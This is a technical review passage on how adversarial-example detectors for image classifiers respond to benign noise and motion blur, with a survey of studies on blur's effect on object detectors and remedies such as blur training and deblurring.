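The mathematics does not determine how often an adversarial detector will mistake blur for an attack, so this has to be measured. A direct test would set the alarm threshold using clean images, apply motion blur to harmless ones, and count the alarms. None of the results below comes from such a test. Researchers have instead measured how their detectors respond to random noise, new photographs and Gaussian blur, nearly always with image classifiers and often with the tiny CIFAR-10 images.

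### Noise that leaves the label unchanged

*Feature-Filter* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test on harmless noise. Its adversarial detector removes fine detail from an image and flags the image if the classifier's label changes. To remove the detail, it rewrites the image as a sum of cosine waves, from gradual changes in brightness to rapid ones, using the same transform as JPEG compression. It keeps the slowest waves, up to a fraction α of the range in each direction, deletes the rest, and converts the result back into an image. The method needs no attacked images for training, and α is its only setting.

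At an α of 0.6 the filter deletes 64% of the waves, yet 50 volunteers still recognised the object in 96.5% of the filtered pictures. Liu and colleagues argue that imperceptible attacks rely on this kind of detail, which people hardly notice, so deleting it should undo an attack without changing a benign image's label.

With α at 0.8, the detector flagged 98.2% of 500 CIFAR-10 images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack and 5.8% of clean ones. Lowering α to 0.5, which filters more strongly, raised the false alarm rate to 34% and caught slightly fewer attacks. On the larger ImageNet photographs, an α of 0.8 gave 98% detection and no false alarms. However, the ImageNet test used only 50 attacked images and apparently about as many clean ones, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 6%.

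For the noise test, Liu and colleagues added three kinds of noise to ImageNet photographs: Gaussian noise, Poisson noise (which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor) and salt-and-pepper noise (stray black and white pixels). They counted an image as naturally noisy only if the noise had not changed the classifier's label. At α = 0.8, they report "top-1" accuracies of 79.4%, 79.4% and 74.6%, respectively, and "top-5" accuracies of 92.2%, 93.4% and 89.8%. They conclude that the detector tolerates natural noise.

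It is unclear what these numbers measure. If top-1 accuracy is the share of noisy images that raised no alarm, the detector flagged about a fifth of images with Gaussian noise, a poor result given that it flagged no clean ones. But the Gaussian figure falls only from 79.4% to 79.1% when the filter deletes almost half of the waves instead of a tenth. The top-5 figures are also close to the classifier's own top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, 93.7%. The table may therefore show how often the classifier labeled the filtered images correctly, in which case the errors would include its ordinary mistakes and would not measure false alarms.

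The selection rule also removes the hardest benign cases, because it leaves out images whose labels change under noise. Such an image probably lay close to a decision boundary, and the filter could easily have changed its label as well. Frames from a camera in a turning car are not selected this way, so they include ones that blur has made ambiguous.

Liu and colleagues did not test blur, but their method might handle it better than noise. At an α of 0.8, the filter deletes waves that repeat more often than once every 2.5 pixels. A 10-pixel motion blur already reduces such waves to about a tenth of their strength or less along the direction of motion, so the filter has little left to remove there. A benign blurred frame should therefore change less under filtering than a sharp one, and keep its label unless the blur has left two labels nearly tied. The blur would not weaken a digital perturbation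 added after the exposure, so the filter could still remove part of it. Noise, by contrast, gives the filter more to delete.

### A separate class for accidental noise

Feature-Filter classifies images only as benign or adversarial. *Discerning the Chaos* (Jain, Roy and colleagues, 2024) presents CIAI, a network that classifies images as unaltered, as containing "intentional" noise (attacks) or as containing "unintentional" noise. These three classes are better suited to a moving camera, since a system could ignore unintentional noise or respond to it by slowing down.

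Jain and colleagues worked with photographs of faces and a classifier that labels each face male or female. For every training face they made four altered copies, two with attacks and two with noise. In their main experiment the attacks were the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack that takes many small steps, and the noises were Gaussian and salt-and-pepper. CIAI turns each image into a list of 128 numbers and keeps one reference point, or centre, for each of the five versions. Training pulls each version towards its own centre and pushes it away from others by minimising terms of the form

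$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{close}} - (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{far}}$$

where $L_{\text{close}}$ measures how far the images lie from their own centres and $L_{\text{far}}$ how far they lie from the wrong ones. One such term separates unaltered images from altered ones, another separates attacks from noise, and a third separates the two attacks and the two noises from each other. Here α is a weight, set to 0.3. The researchers then froze the network and trained three small layers on top to choose the class.

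On 19,962 test faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, CIAI correctly classified 99.5% of unaltered faces and at least 99.5% of faces under each of five attacks. Three of the attacks were not in its training set but were closely related to those that were. CIAI correctly classified 99.6% of faces with salt-and-pepper noise but only 91.33% of those with Gaussian noise, even though it had trained on both. It correctly classified 94.30% of faces with speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel value by a random factor and was not in the training set.

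These figures give only an upper bound on the false alarm rate. CIAI misclassified 8.67% of the faces with Gaussian noise and 5.70% of those with speckle, but the published accuracy doesn't show how many it labelled as attacks and how many as unaltered faces. Only the attack labels would be false alarms, so the rate could be anywhere from 0 to those percentages. Jain and colleagues show one noisy face that CIAI failed to identify as noisy, and the gender classifier still classified that face correctly, with 25% less confidence. CIAI could well mistake mild noise for no noise, in which case the true false alarm rate is nearer the bottom of the range.

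The noise in this experiment was easy to tell from the attacks because it barely affected the gender classifier's accuracy, which was 99.6% on unaltered faces and about 98% on noisy ones. The attacks cut accuracy to between 0.02% and 5.67%. Heavy motion blur would have an effect between these two, and might cause errors often enough to make blurred images harder to distinguish from attacked ones.

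Jain and colleagues list blurring among the accidental changes to an image, but noise is the only such change in their main results tables. They also used CIFAR-10-C, which includes blur, and put their CIFAR results in a supplement. Success on speckle is weak evidence of success on blur, since a blurred face may not fall near either of the noise centres. CIAI would still assign it to one of the three classes, and nothing in the training determines which.

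A second version of CIAI, trained on the smaller LFW collection of faces, was less accurate even on images without degradation. It misclassified 8.1% of unaltered faces and recognised 84.2% of faces altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which it had not trained on. When a detector makes this many mistakes on clean images, its false alarms on degraded ones are hard to interpret, so any blur test needs to include the false-alarm rates for both clean and blurred images.

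### New photographs instead of degraded ones

Zhou and colleagues tested how readily USAD, their two-sample test, raises an alarm over a different kind of benign shift. They gave it clean images from CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected to resemble the original CIFAR-10 test set as closely as possible. The shift is a change of sample, with the same ten kinds of object and no blur or other degradation.

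The test used 30 reference sets of 100 images, each paired with 100 windows of 50 images. Zhou and colleagues report results for USAD's two component statistics, not for the combined test. The statistic for instability under noise flagged 7.77% of the CIFAR-10.1 windows, and the statistic for the spread of features flagged 9.75%. Both flagged every window of images attacked by PGD with a perturbation budget of 4.

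So even a careful attempt to collect the same kind of photograph again pushed false alarms well above the usual 5%. A blurred street scene differs from a sharp reference set far more visibly than one set of sharp photographs differs from another, but only changes in feature spread or stability affect these statistics, so visible difference is an imperfect guide to the false alarm rate.

More encouragingly, the harmless and attacked windows were almost perfectly separable, with AUROCs of 0.9996 and 1.0000. When Zhou and colleagues raised the threshold until only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 windows set off an alarm, the instability statistic still detected 99.57% of attacked windows and the spread statistic 99.93%. The problem was the threshold, which a defender with examples of the harmless shift could correct.

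The researchers chose the threshold on CIFAR-10.1, so the 1% alarm rate holds for that dataset but does not predict the rate under another shift. To set a threshold for blurred video, the defender would need examples of blur. The amount of blur also varies, so a threshold loose enough for a 20-pixel smear might miss attacks on sharp frames, and one set on a 2-pixel smear might flag every frame of a fast turn.

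The attacked windows in the comparison were also fairly easy to detect, because every image in them was adversarial and the budget was 4. Elsewhere in the study, with a budget of 1 and the ordinary 5% threshold, the spread statistic flagged 65.3% of PGD windows but only 26.1% of windows from AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. Detection also fell when fewer images in a window were attacked. With a budget of 8 and windows of 50 images, the combined test raised an alarm 65% of the time for five attacked images, 15% for two, and 5% for one, which was no more often than on clean windows. Raising the threshold to tolerate blur would lower all these rates further, and even without that change, an attacker who altered two frames in every 50 would escape most of the time.

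### When blur counts as an attack

*Provable Adversarial Detection* is the only paper here that measures how adversarial detectors respond to blur. It treats Gaussian blur as an attack, so the 73% of blurred CIFAR-10 images that its method flagged count as correct detections and the rest as misses.

The parameter list for the "attack" in this case gives a single blur width, a standard deviation of one pixel, and no search for the blur that would best fool the classifier. The study also counts defocus blur, the effect of an unfocused lens, as a benign corruption, so two nearly identical images could be labeled differently because one came from the attack part of the evaluation and the other from the benign part.

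The study's comparison with older detectors shows how much the results depend on the label. The study reports each detector's overall accuracy and the share of altered images it flagged. Assuming equal numbers of clean and altered images, we can calculate the false alarm rate on clean images from these two figures. For each older detector, the rate is almost the same whichever attack we use in the calculation. For the study's own method, it ranges from 0.9% to 4.1%, and the table shows 1.6%, the value that both the blur and the PGD results give. The Mahalanobis detector is the feature-distance score of Lee and colleagues, and MagNet checks how well a network trained to copy clean images can reproduce the input.

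| Adversarial detector | Clean images flagged | Gaussian-blurred images flagged | PGD-attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Provable Adversarial Detection* | 1.6% | 73.0% | 97.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 12.8% | 12.4% | 95.3% |
| Feature squeezing | 21.1% | 24.5% | 69.9% |
| MagNet | 25.9% | 23.1% | 87.9% |

The Mahalanobis detector flagged blurred images no more often than clean ones. Its accuracy on blurred and clean images is 49.8%, equivalent to guessing, if blur counts as an attack. The same result is desirable if blur counts as benign, because it means the blur caused no extra false alarms.

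Whether blur counts as an attack can change which detector scores better, even though each detector flags the same images either way. Take a hypothetical test with 1,000 clean images, 1,000 blurred images and 1,000 images attacked by PGD, flagged at the rates in the table. If blur counts as an attack, the new method is far better, catching 85% of attacks with 1.6% false alarms, while the Mahalanobis detector catches 54% with 12.8% false alarms. If blur counts as benign, the new method catches 97% of attacks but flags 37% of benign images, while the Mahalanobis detector catches 95% and flags 13%, which would make the older detector the better choice for a camera that often produces blurred frames.

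This result also eases the earlier worry that feature distances would treat every blurred frame as abnormal, at least for mild blur on small pictures. But the Mahalanobis detector may have ignored blur because it responds to very little, and it missed many attacks too. It caught only 51% of images altered by AutoAttack, and its detection rate fell to 55% in a further PGD test, apparently with a smaller budget.

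The new method's response to blur was also unstable, with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points around its 73%, compared with one or two for the other attacks. The method recognised blur more readily on other data. Its accuracy on blurred and clean images together was 85.7% on CIFAR-10, 87.3% on small pictures of clothing and 93.9% on handwritten Japanese characters. If blur is harmless, those higher accuracies mean more false alarms.

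The study also lists natural changes other than blur as attacks. The method flagged 95.3% of images rotated by 8 degrees, which is how much a drone tilts its camera in an ordinary turn. It also flagged 96.3% of images in which five randomly chosen pixels had been changed, which resembles a sensor with a few faulty pixels. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 13.3% of the rotated images and 16.1% of those with changed pixels, again close to its rate on clean images.

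In its one test of benign corruption, which used Gaussian noise, the study reports an accuracy of 96.43%, a precision of 0.97 (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 0.96 (the share of positive cases flagged). These measures are calculated from two groups of images, which the table does not identify. The method flagged about 3% of the noisy images if the positive cases were attacked images and the negative cases were noisy benign ones, but 96% if the positive cases were the noisy images and the negative cases were clean ones.

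The accompanying text supports the favourable reading, concluding that the method does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks. Still, a detector that flags 96% of images with five changed pixels but only 3% of images with noise in every pixel would be odd. The study could easily have settled the question by reporting how many images were flagged in each group. The appendix gives no figures for motion blur or the other benign corruptions it names.

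The two-class version of CIAI, which separates unaltered images from modified ones, has the same labelling problem. Jain and colleagues trained it on CelebA and tested it on two other collections of faces. When they added Gaussian noise, it flagged 79.95% of the AgeDB faces and 89.90% of the LFW faces, which they report as detection accuracy. In a system meant to raise an alarm only for attacks, these would be false alarm rates. The three-class version avoids this problem by giving noise its own class, so the two versions' results measure different skills and should not be compared directly.

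The studies use incompatible definitions of a harmless image. Liu and colleagues call noise natural if it leaves the classifier's label unchanged. The two-class form of CIAI treats any modified image as a positive case. *Provable Adversarial Detection* separates images by the type of change and puts Gaussian blur and defocus blur in opposite categories. For blur from a moving camera, the cause of the change is a more useful criterion, because the alarm is supposed to indicate tampering. A frame that nobody has tampered with is harmless even if blur causes the classifier to mislabel it. Researchers can then report separately how many false alarms occurred on misclassified frames.

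### Judging a shift by its effect on the model

Some researchers set aside the cause of a failure, since a driver may care more that the vision system has failed than why. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) takes this approach to out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs that differ from the training data. Most methods for that task flag any unfamiliar input, whereas TASTE is meant to respond only to differences that affect a particular model's output.

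Write $f$ for the model's output, such as its confidence in one class, and $p$ for the probability density of the training images. TASTE computes

$$\mathcal{L}_p f(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

for each input $x$. The gradient $\nabla f$ describes how the output changes with each pixel, $\nabla \log p$ points towards images more typical of the training data, and $\Delta f$ measures how sharply the output curves. Under mild conditions, the average of this quantity over the training distribution is exactly zero. If the data shift to a new distribution $q$, the average becomes

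$$-\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

which is large only if the shift and the model's sensitivity point in similar directions.

Suppose, for example, that training images have two pixels, each independently following a standard normal distribution, and that the model's output is $x_1 - x_2$. Then $\mathcal{L}_p f(x) = x_2 - x_1$, which averages zero. Brightening both pixels by $m$ changes neither this average nor the model's output. Brightening $x_1$ and darkening $x_2$ by $m$ moves the average to $-2m$ and raises the output by $2m$. The two shifts are equally large, but TASTE responds only to the one that changes the model's output. In an experiment of this kind, Kozyra and Reinert found that prediction error and the TASTE score rose and fell together as the direction of the shift varied, while a score based only on the data's density hardly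 changed.

Because $p$ is unknown for real images, TASTE takes $\nabla \log p$ from a trained generative model and subtracts the average score on training data to correct for some of the model's errors. It flags an image if the absolute value of the corrected score, $r$, exceeds a threshold taken from the top α of scores on held-out training images, where α is the intended false alarm rate. As written, this rule would produce twice the intended rate if the scores are symmetric around zero, because the threshold is set from one tail but applied to both. This is easy to fix. A more serious limit is that the calibration covers only images like the training data, so it does not guarantee the false alarm rate on blurred frames if the training images were sharp.

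Kozyra and Reinert tested TASTE separately on corrupted images and attacked images. They report that its score closely follows the loss of accuracy and that the method is competitive with established ones, with gains that depend on the type of shift. Alarms are intended for both kinds of shift, so the score should rise when motion blur removes detail the classifier relies on or when an attack exploits that detail. It should change little under blur that the classifier can tolerate.

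This would be a sensible warning in a car, but it doesn't show whether the system is under attack, which is what an adversarial detector is for. An operator who sees the alarm during a turn can't tell whether the turn or an attacker caused it. If one scored TASTE as an adversarial detector, with blurred frames as the benign half of the test, its alarms on harmful blur would count as false positives, even though it was working as designed.

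Older out-of-distribution methods have the same ambiguity and are also worse at finding attacks. Jain and colleagues tested two that work on an already trained network, ODIN and ReAct. ReAct limits unusually strong activations inside the network. On attacked and unaltered faces from CelebA-HQ, a high-quality subset of CelebA, ODIN had an accuracy of about 76% and ReAct between 90% and 94%, compared with over 99% for CIAI. Including blurred faces among the benign images would have been a harder test for methods designed to flag anything unfamiliar.

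### What "generalisation" refers to

Papers on adversarial detectors often report that a method generalises, but this usually means that it works across different attacks, not that it works in bad weather, darkness or blur. *FeatureLens*, whose title describes the framework as "highly generalizable", reports accuracies of 97.8% to 99.75% when the training and test images come from the same attack. Its generalisation figures, 86.17% to 99.6%, come from training on one attack and testing on another. The attacked images come from the fast gradient sign method, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial examples.

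This test is useful because a defender rarely knows which attack to expect. But it changes only the adversarial half of the data, so it doesn't show what happens when the benign half changes. The errors behind an accuracy of 86% could also be missed attacks, false alarms, or both.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* also reports generalisation to new attacks, in enough detail to separate missed attacks from false alarms. The researchers trained the detector on the fast gradient sign method and PGD and tested it on four other attacks. It caught 98% to 100% of the new attacks, but its precision fell to between 89% and 95%. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, that means it flagged roughly 5% to 12% of the clean ones, compared with about 1% to 4% in the main experiment. Changing the training attacks alone therefore more than doubled the false alarms for each of the four attacks, with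 no blur or other degradation in the clean images.

The same study tests generalisation to new models. A detector trained on attacks against ResNet-18 was 87% to 98% accurate on attacks against another network, FourierNet. For two models that process both images and text, accuracy ranged from 83% to 91%, although most AUROCs were 0.99. An AUROC of 0.99 would normally allow about 95% accuracy at the best threshold. The gap suggests that the detector still ranked attacked images above clean ones but that its decision threshold no longer suited the new data, which could also happen with blur.

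Jain and colleagues tested the two-class CIAI, trained on CelebA, on other collections of faces. It correctly passed 99.2% of unaltered faces from AgeDB and all of those from LFW. This test is closer to a natural shift because the benign photographs themselves change, as they did in USAD's test on CIFAR-10.1. But the new photographs were still clear, so we can infer little from it about how CIAI would handle images from a shaking camera.

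Motion blur would particularly affect the image statistics in FeatureLens. Of its 51 numbers, 36 form a histogram of the directions in which brightness changes. Horizontal blur weakens only the horizontal changes, so the histogram becomes lopsided. Nine more describe spatial frequencies, including how much of the image's energy lies in fine detail. FeatureLens was designed on the assumption that attacks raise this energy, but blur lowers it. Another measures how far an image is from a reference set of normal images, and blur would probably increase that distance.

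Less fine detail makes a blurred frame look less like an attack, but a lopsided histogram and a greater distance from normal images make it look more unusual. The classifier's training examples determine how much weight each of these effects gets. An attack on a blurred frame complicates detection further, because the perturbation restores some of the fine detail that the blur removed. Judged by fine detail alone, an attacked blurred frame could look more like an ordinary sharp photograph than a benign blurred frame does.

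## Controlled tests of object detectors on blurred images

The tests so far used classifiers, but a car or drone runs an object detector. An adversarial-input detector like Lee and colleagues' would take the object detector's features as input, and one like Bahat and colleagues' would take its outputs. If blur changes those features or outputs, the adversarial-input detector's score can change even without an attack.

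Researchers have measured the effect of blur on object detectors much more thoroughly than its effect on adversarial detectors. The studies below included no adversarial attacks or adversarial detectors. They show how much blur alone changes the outputs, and sometimes the features, that an adversarial detector would use.

### From a smeared edge to a missing box

The early layers of an object detector respond to edges and fine texture, and later layers combine these responses into parts and whole objects. Blur makes sudden changes in brightness gradual, so layers tuned to sharp edges respond more weakly. This affects thin objects most. For example, a sideways blur of 10 pixels replaces each pixel with the average of 10 pixels in its row. If a pole is 4 pixels wide and 100 levels darker than its background, each average includes at most 4 pole pixels, so the pole becomes a smear 13 pixels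 wide and at most 40 levels darker than the background.

Weaker features tend to lower the confidence score that the object detector gives each box. Object detectors discard boxes below a confidence cut-off, so a pedestrian found easily in a sharp frame can vanish from the output in a blurred one. Boxes that survive may be in the wrong place, because a smeared object has no definite edge. Suppose an object is $w$ pixels wide and a blur of length $L$ spreads it evenly to both sides. A box around the whole smear then overlaps the object's true box by about

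$$\frac{w}{w+L}$$

on the measure used for mAP. With a 10-pixel blur, this is 0.8 for a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 0.5 for a distant one 10 pixels wide, which is the usual limit for a correct detection.

Attacks can have the same effects as motion blur. For example, either a patch or a fast turn can make a person's box disappear. A temporal-consistency check might compare each new box with the one predicted from earlier frames and raise an alarm if they overlap by less than 0.7. A 20-pixel blur on the nearer pedestrian would trigger the alarm, because a box around the smear overlaps the predicted box by only 0.67.

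### Simulating a shaking camera

In *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, Sayed and Brostow (2020) measured how much accuracy object detectors lose when the camera moves, and tested five kinds of remedy. They needed blurred images with correct bounding boxes, but COCO contains very few blurred photographs, so they blurred sharp ones.

Their program generates a random camera path. The camera starts with a random velocity, which changes at every step by

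$$\Delta v = P\,(\Delta v_g - I x_t)$$

where $\Delta v_g$ is a random push, $x_t$ is the camera's position relative to its starting point, and $I$ sets how strongly it tends to return there. Occasionally the program adds a jerk in a random direction. Three values of $P$ give jittery, back-and-forth and nearly straight movement.

The program converts the path into a blur kernel, a small grid of weights showing how much of the exposure the camera spent at each position. It then replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. To imitate different exposure times, it cuts the path off after 1/25, 1/10, 1/5 or 1/2 of its length, or uses all of it. The full path is 96 long, apparently in pixels, so the five lengths would be about 4, 10, 19, 48 and 96 pixels. A jittery path doubles back on itself, so it smears the image over a smaller area than a straight path of the same length.

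Sayed and Brostow tested Faster R-CNN, a long-established object detector, on 5,000 COCO photographs. They tried these remedies:

- Deblurring each image with the network of Nah and colleagues before passing it to the object detector.
- Shrinking the image along the main directions of the blur, then stretching the resulting features back. The program knew the exact blur kernel, which a real camera would not.
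- Treating blur as one more unfamiliar kind of input. AugMix, a general training method, blends photographs with randomly altered copies of themselves. Another method adjusts the network's internal normalisation slightly towards each new image.
- Training on a mixture of 10% sharp and 90% blurred photographs, with the boxes adjusted to fit the blur.
- Training separate networks for different kinds of blur, with a small extra network to choose between them.

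The table gives mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5, scored against COCO's original boxes. The paper's supplement lists these same scores for all three kinds of camera movement. They are probably the scores for back-and-forth movement, because the networks trained for that movement did best on the long exposures.

| Method | Sharp | Path of about 4 pixels | About 19 pixels | About 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
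| Unchanged object detector | 58.5 | 51.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| Deblurring first | 55.5 | 49.2 | 30.3 | 6.3 |
| Adjusted normalisation | 52.1 | 46.5 | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| AugMix | 59.3 | 53.1 | 20.7 | 8.2 |
| Blur training | 56.5 | 54.9 | 46.9 | 31.4 |
| Blur training and shrinking | 55.7 | 54.3 | 46.2 | 31.4 |
| Specialist networks | 58.6 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 35.9 |

Training on blurred images helped by far the most. Also shrinking the image gave no further improvement, even when the blur was known exactly. The general-purpose methods helped little at the longer exposures, and adjusting the normalisation lowered scores on sharp images by six points.

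The specialist networks avoided the small drop in performance on sharp images that ordinary blur training caused, but they depend on choosing the right network for each image. One trained only on long, nearly straight blur scored just 14.8 on sharp photographs. The network that made the choice sorted images into four groups (sharp or slightly blurred, and three kinds of long blur) with 93% accuracy. An adversarial detector such as USAD could use a similar network to choose reference frames with matching blur.

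### Why deblurring helped only partly

Deblurring worked best on moderate blur. It raised the unchanged object detector's score from 32.6 to 42.1 for a blur path of about 10 pixels and nearly doubled the score at 19 pixels. It made little difference at 96 pixels and slightly lowered the score on sharp and barely blurred images. It also made processing about 12 times slower.

A possible explanation from Sayed and Brostow is that researchers design deblurring networks to produce pictures that look good to people, while object detectors are very sensitive to any departure from the images they trained on. Long blur also destroys some detail completely, so a deblurring network can only guess at what was there.

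Adding deblurring to blur training lowered the object detector's score from 46.9 to 40.4 at 19 pixels of blur and from 31.4 to 15.9 at 96 pixels. The detector had learned to handle smeared objects, and deblurring probably replaced the smears with artefacts absent from its training images.

Results on other footage were less consistent. On REDS, a collection of blurred frames made from sharp video, deblurring raised the unchanged object detector's score from 24.4 to 31.8, about as high as the specialist networks' scores. It lowered the score on sharp frames by 1.5 points, compared with 5.1 for ordinary blur training. But on the high-speed footage of Nah and colleagues, deblurring lowered the score from 19.6 to 2.2 on blurred frames and from 35.9 to 10.6 on sharp frames. In a second test with newly blurred frames from the same footage, deblurring raised the score on blurred frames from 22.3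 to 26.7, so something may have gone wrong in the first test. None of this footage came with bounding boxes, so Sayed and Brostow used another object detector's predictions on the sharp frames as the correct answers.

### Fitting the boxes to the smear

An object detector learns where objects are from the boxes supplied with its training images. If those images are blurred but the boxes are left unchanged, some of the boxes will be wrong. For example, if an object is 20 pixels wide and a straight 20-pixel blur runs to the right from its original position, the centre of the smear is 10 pixels to the right of the centre of the box. A predicted box of the right size in the middle of the smear then has an intersection over union of only one third with the supplied box, so it counts as a mistake.

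Sayed and Brostow fixed this by shifting each kernel so that its average position matched the original one. Networks trained without this correction scored 40.8 instead of 46.9 at 19 pixels, and 25.7 instead of 31.4 at 96. The widely used common corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich lack the correction. That is harmless for a classifier, but an object detector tested on them can lose points for boxes that fit the blurred object well.

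Their other change was to enlarge the boxes. If the kernel reaches $|x^-|$ pixels to the left and $|x^+|$ to the right, the new left edge and width are

$$\hat{b}_x = b_x - |x^-|, \qquad \hat{b}_w = b_w + |x^-| + |x^+|$$

and the height changes in the same way. The enlarged box covers every place the object occupied during the exposure. Its edges coincide with the visible ends of the smear, so the network no longer has to guess where inside the smear the sharp object would have been.

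Training with enlarged boxes raised the score from 46.9 to 50.6 at 19 pixels and from 31.4 to 38.4 at 96, with almost no change on sharp images. These scores are not strictly comparable, because the test also used enlarged boxes as the correct answers. But the unchanged object detector gained less than a point when scored against the enlarged boxes, so they were probably not much easier to match. Combining enlarged boxes with specialist networks gave the best results, 43.8 at 96 pixels and 58.6 on sharp images.

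However, the bounding box no longer shows the object's true size, so a temporal-consistency check would have to allow for boxes that widen and narrow as the blur changes, or subtract the blur length first.

### Newer object detectors and harder scenes

Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *OD-VIRAT*, also found large losses in accuracy in several designs newer than Faster R-CNN. They trained five families of object detector on surveillance video and tested them on 2,786 frames of similar footage, with synthetic motion blur at five severities. The test frames were filmed from a height, mostly from rooftops, and many of the people and vehicles in them look small.

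RetinaNet scored an mAP of about 70 on unaltered frames and roughly a third of that at the highest severity. Deformable DETR, the most accurate family with scores of up to 75, also fell to about a third of its original score. DETR did worst, dropping from between 47 and 57 to below 10. RTMDet's score at severity 5 was about a third of its score at severity 1, so its total loss relative to unaltered frames was larger if the mildest blur had already lowered its score.

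YOLOX is harder to judge because Ullah and colleagues report that its score fell about threefold at severity 4 and fourfold at severity 5 under "Gaussian Blur", which is not one of the four corruptions they tested. They may have meant motion blur or Gaussian noise. YOLOX and RetinaNet did better than the other three detectors on an example image with motion blur at severity 3, but one image is weak evidence.

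The blur in this test was also unrealistic for the footage. The cameras were fixed, so real motion blur would mostly affect people and vehicles moving against a sharp background. Blurring the whole frame imitates a shaking camera, so the results are more relevant to small objects seen from a moving drone than to ordinary surveillance.

Degradations can also occur together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, built a benchmark for the cameras of self-steering boats. The researchers, from KU Leuven, TU Delft and Columbia University, combined the 15 common corruptions with ten new ones, including rain, droplets on the lens, sun glare and several mixtures. They applied them at five severities to three collections of images from seas and inland waterways. For each corruption $c$, they measured the share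 of accuracy that an object detector kept:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\frac{\text{mAP}_{s,c}}{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $s$ is the severity. Averaging in this way makes it easy to compare corruptions, but it can hide a collapse at the highest severity behind good results at the lowest.

Mixtures of corruptions can be much worse than single ones. YOLOv8n, a small object detector, lost 43.0% of its accuracy when Wang and colleagues altered the contrast of ship photographs, and 59.5% when they also added raindrops. One of their five fixed mixtures combines motion blur with sun glare. Motion blur with sensor noise is more worrying for a camera at dusk, but it can occur in their benchmark only as one of many randomly chosen pairs.

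### Where blur affects the network

In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these failures inside open-vocabulary object detectors, which find objects described in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories. They compared 45 versions of six models on COCO images with several kinds of synthetic degradation, including motion blur at a single strength.

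Motion blur cut the score of the smallest YOLO-World model from 37.5 to 20.3, so it kept 54% of its accuracy. GLIP-T fell from 46.6 to 29.6 and kept 63%. An early version of GLEE-Plus fell from 44.0 to 36.9 and kept 84%. Pathak and colleagues call the share of accuracy a model keeps its relative robustness, but a higher share does not always mean better detection. A later version of GLEE-Plus, trained on more data including COCO, kept 73% of its accuracy but scored 44.1 on the blurred images, about the same as the early version's score on sharp ones.

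Most of the differences in robustness came from the backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features. Models with similar backbones lost similar shares of their accuracy, even when their other parts and training data differed. Under motion blur on COCO, robustness had a correlation of 0.77 with model size and 0.42 with the amount of training data. Detectors also found larger objects more easily in degraded images, as the overlap formula would suggest.

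To see how degradation affected features across the network, the researchers recorded them at four depths in the backbone and at two later stages, then plotted them in two dimensions using a standard method. If degraded and sharp images formed separate clusters, the degradation had changed the features substantially. The clusters were clearly separate in the early layers and overlapped more in the deeper layers. They overlapped most after the stage that combines visual features of different scales with the text.

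An adversarial detector that reads early layers could raise more false alarms on degraded frames than one that reads deep layers, because early features change more. However, the evidence for this difference between layers comes mainly from pixelation, made by shrinking an image and enlarging it again. Motion blur caused little or no visible separation in the two-dimensional plots, yet GLIP-T still lost more than a third of its accuracy. Such plots can evidently miss changes that affect the object detector, and they might also miss changes that would raise a feature-distance score.

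### Deblurring drone video

Deblurring has improved since Sayed and Brostow tested it, partly because newer methods use several frames at once. *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* (Hu, Huang and Ishikawa, 2026) describes one such method, designed for drones. The system estimates how far each pixel has moved since the previous frame and processes the image in more detail when the movement is large. It then aligns up to eight earlier frames with the current one and suppresses regions that do not match. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, produces the sharpened frame.

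The researchers added synthetic blur to VisDrone-VID2019, a collection of 79 drone videos, and ran the object detector RT-DETR on the result with and without deblurring. Without deblurring, its mAP was 21.5. Four earlier deblurring methods raised this to between 29.2 and 33.8, and the new one raised it to 35.1. At the looser overlap threshold of 0.5, the score rose from 45.2 to 64.7.

These gains are much larger than those of Sayed and Brostow at long exposures, but the two studies used different blur, images and object detectors. Hu and colleagues give no score for the original sharp video, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy their system recovered, or whether it would harm frames that were already sharp.

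The best version was also too slow to keep up with a camera running at 30 frames a second. It took 40 milliseconds per frame, and the camera delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. Using only one earlier frame cut the time to 30 milliseconds but lowered the mAP to 31.0. A drone's on-board computer would probably take longer per frame.

### Choosing between the remedies

Blur training adds no processing time when the detector runs, and in the COCO tests it helped far more than deblurring at long exposures. However, it lowered accuracy on sharp images by two points on COCO and five on REDS. Specialist networks removed this loss on COCO and reduced it to two points on REDS, but they use more memory and need a reliable way to recognise the blur. Deblurring leaves the object detector unchanged, which helps if nobody can retrain it, but it adds processing time to every frame.

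Retraining a detector on too narrow a range of images can sharply reduce its accuracy on other images. Pathak and colleagues retrained GLIP-T on driving images that included rain, snow and fog. This raised its score on driving images from 31.4 to 66.4 but cut its COCO score from 46.6 to 3.0. Training only a small set of added components gave scores of 55.2 on driving images and 33.4 on COCO. Retraining also gave the model practice at finding vehicles and traffic signs, so the driving scores do not measure robustness alone.

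Training the deblurring network and the object detector together could preserve the information the object detector uses, even if the restored image looks worse to a person. None of these studies tried this, and both studies of deblurring passed the restored image to a separate object detector.

Any of these remedies could make a working adversarial detector less reliable. Retraining the object detector changes its features, so the class centres used in a feature-distance score would have to be recalculated. If the system deblurs frames, its adversarial detector could inspect either the original or the deblurred version. The original contains the attacker's perturbation intact, but the object detector receives the deblurred version. Deblurring could weaken the perturbation, strengthen it or add artificial texture that looks like one. A system that uses detail from earlier frames could also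 carry traces of an attack into later ones.

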